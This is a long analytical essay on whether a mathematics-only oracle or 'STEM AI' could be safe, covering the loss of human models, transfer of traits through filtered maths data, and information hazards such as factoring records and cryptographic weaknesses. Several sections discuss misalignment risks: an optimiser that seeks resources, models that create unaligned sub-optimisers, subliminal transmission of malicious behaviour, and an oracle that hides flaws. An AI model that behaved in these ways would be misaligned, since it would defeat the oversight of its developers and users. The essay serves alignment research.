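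Their main argument is that audits are more reliable when the AI knows nothing about the auditors. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and experts inspect the design before anyone builds it. A design that looks good to the experts probably is good if the AI knows nothing about them, but an AI that has learned what experts approve of may produce a design that looks better than it is.

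An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and experts approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. Now suppose another AI produces the same mix but has learned to make bad designs look convincing, so experts approve 80% of the bad ones. An approved design then has only a 53% chance of being good, barely higher than the 50% chance it had before inspection.

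Keeping the system ignorant of people does not remove the problem completely. If people repeatedly reject bad designs and modify the system that produced them, they gradually select for systems whose mistakes they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when people revise the system, whereas an AI that models people can aim for their approval every time it compares two designs.

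The main argument for keeping a system ignorant of people is weakest in pure mathematics, where a proof checker already checks the system's proofs independently. The argument still applies to some extent if the checker is faulty, as Lean's kernel was, because a system that understood the mistakes programmers make would have a better idea of where to look for bugs.

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that ignorance makes errors in the AI's design less dangerous. If a programmer accidentally reverses a sign in the goal of a system that cares about human welfare, the system will try to make people miserable, whereas a puzzle-solving system with the same error will avoid solving puzzles. It also takes only a small change to turn a system with accurate models of people into one that manipulates them, and an extortionist can pressure a system that cares about people by threatening them.

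Their last two arguments are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, a possibility Bostrom called "mind crime". Because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them well might also develop parts that pursue goals, although the two researchers think this adds only a little risk.

They acknowledge several difficulties. Even an abstract puzzle contains traces of whoever designed it. People find it hard to specify a useful task completely, and a system with no human model cannot guess what they left out. It may also perform worse if imitating human thought is the best way to solve hard problems. Like Bob, they ask how anyone would turn a superhuman theorem prover into a better future.

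Human oversight also makes it harder to keep a system ignorant of people, because those who supervise and correct its reasoning teach it about themselves. Developers may have to choose between a system that knows little about its supervisors and one whose reasoning the supervisors have shaped. The choice is easier for a theorem prover, since a proof checker can do much of the supervising, though it evaluates only the finished proof.

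Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether to use human models, and should either use them very well or avoid them altogether. They suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment would be much less likely to acquire such models than one trained on human text and video. This resembles Chalmers's virtual world, though they do not attribute the idea to him. They also list boxing and some versions of oracle AI and tool AI among earlier work that does not rely on modelling people.

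### STEM AI

STEM AI is the proposal in modern machine learning closest to a mathematics-only oracle. It was one of eleven proposals that Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, compared in 2020. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which partly show how a network processes information, to make sure that the model was not reasoning about anything else.

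Hubinger refers readers to Kumar and Garrabrant's essay for the value of avoiding human models, so one line of influence is documented, from the early work on oracles and boxes through that essay to STEM AI. He does not mention oracles, Chalmers or the ZF design in his section on STEM AI. A system that is given only mathematics resembles all of these, but the text does not support any closer connection.

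Hubinger judges every proposal under the same four headings. One is outer alignment, which means that people would like the result if a model actually pursued the objective its developers trained it on. He thinks STEM AI is probably not outer aligned, because the best possible solver of scientific problems would have reasons to acquire resources, which would put it in conflict with people. He adds that this argument concerns the theoretical limit, and that a real STEM AI might still be safe if something prevented such behaviour from developing.

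Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues the intended objective. For a STEM AI, the hope is that the model never considers anything outside its sandbox, the set of problems its developers give it. Hubinger objects that such a model could still create other models that consider more. Suppose its owners ask for the best program to compress a very large file, which is a purely mathematical task. If the file contains millions of letters and diaries, the best program will have to predict what people write. The STEM AI could design a general learning method without considering people, and that method would acquire a model of them once someone ran it on the file.

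Hubinger sees two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent the model from doing any optimisation of its own, so that it only makes predictions. Or they could ensure that any optimisation is myopic, meaning that the model optimises its output against some fixed standard, regardless of the consequences. He hopes either would be easier if the system had no models of humans, since learning to model agents may make a network more like an agent.

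The first remedy looks difficult for mathematics, because finding hard proofs requires search. Developers can write some of the search as ordinary code and use the network only to suggest promising steps. The myopic standard suits mathematics unusually well, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on what happens after it is printed. Neither approach guarantees anything about what the network has learned to do internally.

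A proposal is training-competitive if a team ahead of its rivals could train its AI that way without losing its lead. In 2020 machine learning had made progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but Hubinger thought it unclear whether hard scientific problems would be easier or harder than language.

Performance competitiveness is the extent to which the finished system could do what people want from advanced AI. A STEM AI could not run a company or write a persuasive speech, but it might help cure major diseases or develop nanotechnology. Hubinger thought its economic benefits could exceed those of any other kind of AI. They might even give its owners enough of an advantage to spend time making other systems safe.

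STEM AI is poorly suited, however, to people who want their first advanced AI to help align the next one. Hubinger writes that it is the only proposal on his list that cannot do alignment work, because its safety depends on never thinking about people, including how to align AIs with them. It might therefore speed up technology and make dangerous AI easier to build, without making anyone better at controlling it. Its owners could direct it towards projects that might help indirectly, such as emulating human brains, but he was unsure whether this would work.

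"Cannot" is slightly too strong, because a mathematics-only system could prove theorems about tiling agents or verify the software that protects a model from theft. Neither task requires any knowledge of what people want. Hubinger's objection holds for the harder part, working out what people would endorse and how to get a system to care about it. The advocates of provably safe systems also lack a specification for this part.

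### What mathematical systems have read

The closest thing to a successful STEM AI is AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in January 2024. It pairs a small language model with a hand-written program that deduces the consequences of a geometric diagram. When the program gets stuck, the model suggests an extra point or line. DeepMind trained the model from scratch on 100 million computer-generated examples and no human-written proofs. AlphaGeometry could only do plane geometry. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it solved 25, while the best earlier system solved 10.

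AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, covers much more of mathematics but is less isolated from human writing. Its developers, Thomas Hubert and colleagues, described it in *Nature* in November 2025. A network suggests steps in Lean, a search program explores them, and the network trains further on the successful proofs. But the network was first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical writing, and then on some 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.

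The practice problems also came from people. DeepMind started with about a million problems in ordinary language and had a version of Gemini, its general language model, translate them into some 80 million formal statements, many of them alternative translations of the same problem. AlphaProof never had to hold a conversation, but it could still learn about people from comments in code and textbook exercises about shoppers and gamblers. It falls between the two options in *Thoughts on Human Models*, since it is neither free of human models nor built to use them well.

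General models are trained on far more text. OpenAI and Anthropic do not normally publish how much they use, but the Chinese company Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its open Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens of text in 119 languages, some of it generated by other models.

| System | Text it learned from | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Computer-generated geometry only | Plane geometry |
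| AlphaProof | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then proofs in Lean | Most formal mathematics |
| Qwen3 | About 36 trillion tokens of all kinds | Conversation, programming, mathematics and much else |

Qwen3 was trained on about 120 times as much text as AlphaProof. The difference in subject matter is more important, because a general model's training text includes novels, arguments, advertisements and advice on negotiation.

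The specialised systems were briefly ahead. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry together reached silver-medal standard, though experts had to translate the problems into Lean and some solutions took days. A year later, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language within the contest's limit of four and a half hours per session. General models also produced the famous proofs of 2026.

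This record counts against STEM AI on training competitiveness. A company that had confined itself to mathematical data would have fallen behind, and AlphaProof already depended on a general model to supply its problems. But the comparison is not fair, because companies spend enormous sums on general models, which they can sell for many purposes, and nobody has spent as much on a system that reads only mathematics. AlphaGeometry shows that a system can perform strongly in a narrow field while knowing nothing about people. It is unknown how far a similar system could go in mathematics as a whole.

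Even with equal funding, a general model may also have an advantage over a specialist because it can learn from informal mathematical papers without filtering them. Mathematicians record much of what they know in these papers, including why a method should work and which approaches failed. A STEM AI could read them too, but they are written to convince people, and removing everything that reveals how people reason and persuade would remove much of what makes them useful.

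### Whether mathematical training stays mathematical

A model trained only on mathematics might still become better at other things. Maggie Huan and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They compared more than 20 open models with extra training in reasoning on tests of mathematics, science, planning, programming, conversation and following instructions. Most models that had improved at mathematics did not improve correspondingly elsewhere.

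The researchers then trained versions of one Qwen3 model on mathematics alone, either by having it imitate worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. Imitation often made the model worse at tasks outside mathematics, whereas the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other subjects much better. Reinforcement learning also changed the model less internally, which suggests that it made better use of abilities the model already had.

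Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in the same year, in a study of reinforcement learning across six fields. Performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in the text used for initial training, improved easily with training in other fields. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved substantially only when the training included them. Both studies show that final training in mathematics can change a general model's other abilities. Because they began with general models, neither shows that a system could learn about people from mathematics alone.

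The loss of ability under imitation would be a poor way to create ignorance. A model that scores worse on conversation after training on mathematics may retain what it learned about people without using it, and a little more training might bring the ability back. A system never trained on text about people would be much more reliably ignorant of them than one that has apparently forgotten.

Mathematical data can also carry traits unrelated to mathematics. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

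They then trained a model on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, written by another model that earlier training had made malicious. They first filtered out wrong answers and anything that looked harmful, so neither a reader nor a proof checker would have found anything wrong with the solutions. The newly trained model still gave malicious replies to unrelated questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for comparison models.

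The effect generally required the two models to share the same starting network. AlphaProof's network and Gemini had different origins, so Gemini's translations are unlikely to have passed on its traits in this way. The risk is greater when a developer has a general model write mathematical exercises and trains a copy of that model on them. A developer who wants a system without human traits would have to start from a fresh network and give up the head start in mathematics that a general model provides.

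## Whether a correct mathematical answer can do harm

Even if a developer trained a network from scratch on mathematics alone and passed all its output through a perfect checker, people would still receive its answers and use them. The last of the five premises is that correct answers do no harm, whoever receives them and however they use them.

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) had already questioned the general idea behind this premise. He defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. He thought such hazards are easy to overlook because they are often subtler than physical threats. His types include data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and idea hazards, which are general ideas that are dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone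 draws attention to a potent idea, even one that is already known.

A correct mathematical answer can be harmful data, such as the factors of one particular number, or a harmful idea, such as a fast way to factor any number. Even if such a method stayed secret, people who learned that somebody had found it would know where to look. In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that an oracle's answers can also shift power among people while the machine stays in its box.

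### How a factoring problem hides a key

An algorithm is a mathematical object, and "this algorithm sorts any list of n numbers in at most so many steps" is a theorem. So a request for a faster algorithm can be a formal question, and people can run the answer. Some of these answers would be valuable immediately, because encryption relies on problems that people believe are hard, and a fast algorithm for one of them could break it.

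RSA, a widely used encryption scheme from 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Its user chooses two secret prime numbers and publishes their product. With the primes 3 and 11, it works like this:

1. The user publishes 33, together with the exponent 3.
2. Someone who wants to send the message 4 calculates 4^3 = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
3. The user calculates (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then finds a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. That number is 7, the private key.
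4. The user calculates 31^7 = 27,512,614,111 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 31. To find the private key the same way, they need the two primes, which are obvious for 33 but extremely hard to find when the published number has hundreds of digits. Checking proposed factors is easy at any size because anyone can divide one number by another, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* points out.

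Suppose somebody asks an oracle, "Which two whole numbers greater than 1 have the product 33?" The question mentions no people. It has only one answer, so the oracle can't choose among correct answers to influence anyone, and a simple program can check the result. But if 33 is part of somebody else's public RSA key, the person who asked can use the answer to read messages encrypted with that key, even though every safeguard has worked.

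Limiting the oracle to one-bit answers hardly helps. People could factor a 2,048-bit key with about a thousand questions by asking whether it has a prime factor below a certain limit, then repeatedly halving the range. Christiano's filter protects people from the oracle, but not from other people who use its answers to do harm.

### The factoring records of September 2026

In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of numbers for people to try to factor. The numbers don't protect anyone's messages, so their factors are safe to publish. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), researchers use the results to recommend key lengths that should remain secure. Two new factoring records followed within 16 days of each other in September 2026.

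| Number | Length in bits | Factored | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | 2020 | 2,700 years on one processor core |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | About 13 years on one graphics processor |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | About 30 years on one graphics processor |

Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition set the earlier of the two records by factoring RSA-260. He used a known method and open-source software, and Cognition's Devin coding agents helped him adapt the software to graphics processors and organise the work. He estimated the cost at about $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Weis factored the larger number with Claude and published the factors in *RSA-896* (2026). Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reports that this calculation took ten days on up to 2,048 graphics processors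 at Anthropic, and that Weis reported no significant speed-up of the underlying algorithm.

The records therefore came from better engineering. They are bad news for anyone who still relies on 1,024-bit keys, but Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, explains that ordinary computers still cannot break 2,048-bit keys. By the usual estimate for the best published method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much computing as factoring an 896-bit one, or about a trillion years on one graphics processor.

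In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, went somewhat further. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that they found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. Longer keys again remained secure.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The answer to a factoring question reveals one key, but a good enough algorithm could reveal all of them. The most general such algorithm would solve 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with at most three terms in each bracket. Engineers can translate the search for a key into such a formula, just as they can with the search for a proof. A fast, practical algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore endanger nearly all encryption.

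Solving 3-SAT by trying every combination of its n unknowns takes about 2^n steps. Over several decades, researchers reduced this to roughly 1.3^n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies a limit to such improvements. It states that for some constant ε greater than zero, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in time 2^(εn).

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an AI-made refutation. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

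2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

Computer scientists write this more loosely as 2^o(n), meaning that the exponent divided by n approaches zero as n grows, but it does so extremely slowly. Suppose the constant hidden by the O is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. For 65,536 unknowns, the formula gives an exponent of n, so the algorithm saves nothing over trying every combination. For 2^256 unknowns, or about 10^77, the exponent is still half of n. The new algorithm would improve on 1.3^n only at around 2^600 unknowns, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

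The real constants are much worse. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones. For formulas with as many brackets as unknowns, the original version needed about 2^33,858 brackets. Working with Claude, Majdoddin reduced this to about 2^420 within days of the announcement. For 3-SAT in general, the improved estimate is still 2^(8.6 billion) unknowns.

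Majdoddin also used a simplified cost model to show that no algorithm in a broad family containing Anthropic's could win on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6,000 unknowns. OpenAI's algorithm is outside that family but needs even larger formulas to win, so neither refutation provides a practical program.

A 2^o(n) algorithm can still be very practical if its exponent grows slowly enough. For an 896-bit number, for example, the factoring method behind the RSA records takes something like 2^80 steps, while trying possible divisors one by one could take about 2^448. RSA had therefore never depended on factoring taking fully exponential time, so the October refutation did not affect it.

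The refutation removed the assumption behind hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems. Brunner and colleagues show that most of these results need only small changes, because an older, weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, remains plausible. For example, the stronger assumption ruled out any algorithm with running time 2^o(√n) for finding a closed route that visits every point once in a network of n points drawn without crossing lines. The weaker one still rules out a running time of 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1/2.

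In an AFP interview that appeared in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo said that the result did not threaten security, but that future extensions might require stronger encryption. He expected improvements because they usually follow a breakthrough. Majdoddin's limits suggest that a practical improvement would need a substantially new idea, though events that same month had shown that AI can supply such ideas.

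### Weaknesses announced without the details

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the flaws are mathematical, they have always existed. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

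They saw no immediate threat to the public. They also said that the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Earlier that week, the US National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Both assessments could be right, since an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later.

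This is the strongest evidence against the premise. The companies believe the findings are correct and have restricted access to them because of how others might use them. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are because the companies are withholding the details to keep them from attackers.

Anthropic had handled an earlier case differently. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum scheme for digital signatures. The other targeted a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for people who already share a key. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication helped designers without exposing anyone's data.

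The December announcement also shows how much harm or good a very short message can do. Rumours had begun before any official warning. On 29 November Elon Musk wrote that several people had told him about a break of RSA-2048, but Rzeczpospolita notes that no company had shown public evidence of one. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites a comment by Axios that governments and companies have to warn the public without causing panic or helping attackers. The owners of an oracle that reported only "yes, a weakness exists" would face the same problem.

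### Mathematics that speeds up AI

Better mathematics could also help developers build more powerful AI. A forum summary of Bostrom's typology, also titled *Information Hazards*, lists an "artificial intelligence hazard" and a "development hazard" among his categories. In October, OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying large matrices, which is a modest example because nobody has yet found a practical use for it. A much better training method would matter more, and would directly raise Hubinger's concern that a STEM AI could advance technology faster than alignment.

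A mathematics-only oracle could prove that a training method reaches the lowest point of a certain kind of curve in fewer steps, but not that the method produces more capable language models. That depends on what people have written and on how large networks happen to learn from it, so developers would still have to run experiments to find out.

An oracle confined to mathematics cannot run those experiments itself, as general AI systems can. It could help only with the parts of AI research that people can state formally, and being good at proving theorems would not necessarily make it good at the other parts.

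### The case for asking anyway

All these harms require a person to use the answer. The early writers mainly feared a machine that pursues its own ends, and societies have far more experience with people who misuse knowledge than with such machines. Someone who uses a private key to steal messages can go to prison, and a bank can replace the key.

This reply defends a weaker premise than the original. If people choose the question and a program checks the answer, the machine gains very little power beyond its choice among valid proofs and any flaw in decision theory that it hides in a proposed AI design. The people who receive the answer may gain a great deal of power, so anyone who proposes a mathematics oracle still has to decide who may use it, even if the box works perfectly.

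Dangerous answers can also be useful. Nadia Heninger, who helped factor RSA-250, said that regular factoring records are needed to update recommended key lengths. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is now moving to new standards. If those standards survive attacks by much stronger mathematicians, people will have better reason to trust them.

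Green allowed for two exceptions. AI might solve all the problems that encryption relies on, or we might live in "Minicrypt", Impagliazzo's name for a world in which people who already share a secret key can communicate securely, but strangers cannot safely agree on a key in public. In either case, an oracle could destroy a form of security that nobody knew how to replace. The December weaknesses were less dangerous because the replacement standards already existed.

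Even when a replacement is available, attackers can usually act sooner than defenders, because they can use a method as soon as they have it, while defenders have to change millions of systems. OpenAI and Anthropic know exactly what they found and have brought the work forward by several years, but they still expect moving their own systems to take until the first half of 2027.

Keeping the answer secret can give defenders more time, but probably not indefinitely. If somebody else has a 30% chance of making the same discovery each year, the chance that the secret lasts three years is 0.7^3, or about 34%. The true yearly chance is unknown, but two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others could too. A spy might also steal the answer. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that the two companies'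 security could withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states.

### Recognising a dangerous question in advance

Owners of an oracle could try to prevent harm by refusing dangerous questions, some of which are easy to recognise. For example, a committee could reject a request for the factors of a 2,048-bit number because such a request has few innocent purposes.

Whether an answer is dangerous depends on facts outside mathematics. RSA-896 is the same kind of number as the modulus in somebody's old RSA key, and its factors are harmless only because a company published it as a puzzle. An oracle with no information about people could not distinguish the two cases. People, or another AI with extensive information about how people use mathematics, would have to screen the questions. Either could still miss a dangerous question in an unfamiliar form, since the same problem can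 be stated in many equivalent ways.

For much of mathematics, nobody can foresee the harmful uses. In the toy example, the exponent 7 undoes the exponent 3 because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763, more than two centuries before RSA. As late as 1940, the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. A committee that judged Euler's question by its foreseeable uses would have approved it, and rightly, because the theorem has done far more good than harm.

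For other questions, the danger depends on the answer. Suppose a bank asks whether any attack of a certain kind can break its cipher in fewer than 2^100 steps. A proof that no such attack exists would be reassuring, but a counterexample could be a working attack. A committee that sees only the question has to decide without knowing which answer will come back. Before the December announcement, Scott Aaronson told The Guardian that there were well-supported rumours of a cryptographic breakthrough at an AI company. According to Rzeczpospolita, he did not know whether it was a way to break encryption or a proof about the foundations of its security.

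The same difficulty affects the verified software that advocates of provably safe systems recommend. An engineer who asks for a proof that a program meets its specification may instead receive an input that makes the program fail. The engineer needs that input to repair the program, but an attacker could also use it to break in.

A better policy would be to screen the answers as well as the questions. A small group could examine each result before release and warn the people who can repair the damage, much as OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government before the public. The group would need relevant expertise and independence from the oracle's owners. One possible model is the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, which Rzeczpospolita describes as an independent body of 21 specialists. But each additional reviewer is another person who could leak a dangerous result.

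Owners could avoid more of the risk by refusing all questions in a sensitive field. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies argued in a joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Such a ban earlier in the year would also have stopped Anthropic's researchers from using Claude to find the weakness in HAWK while the scheme was still a candidate.
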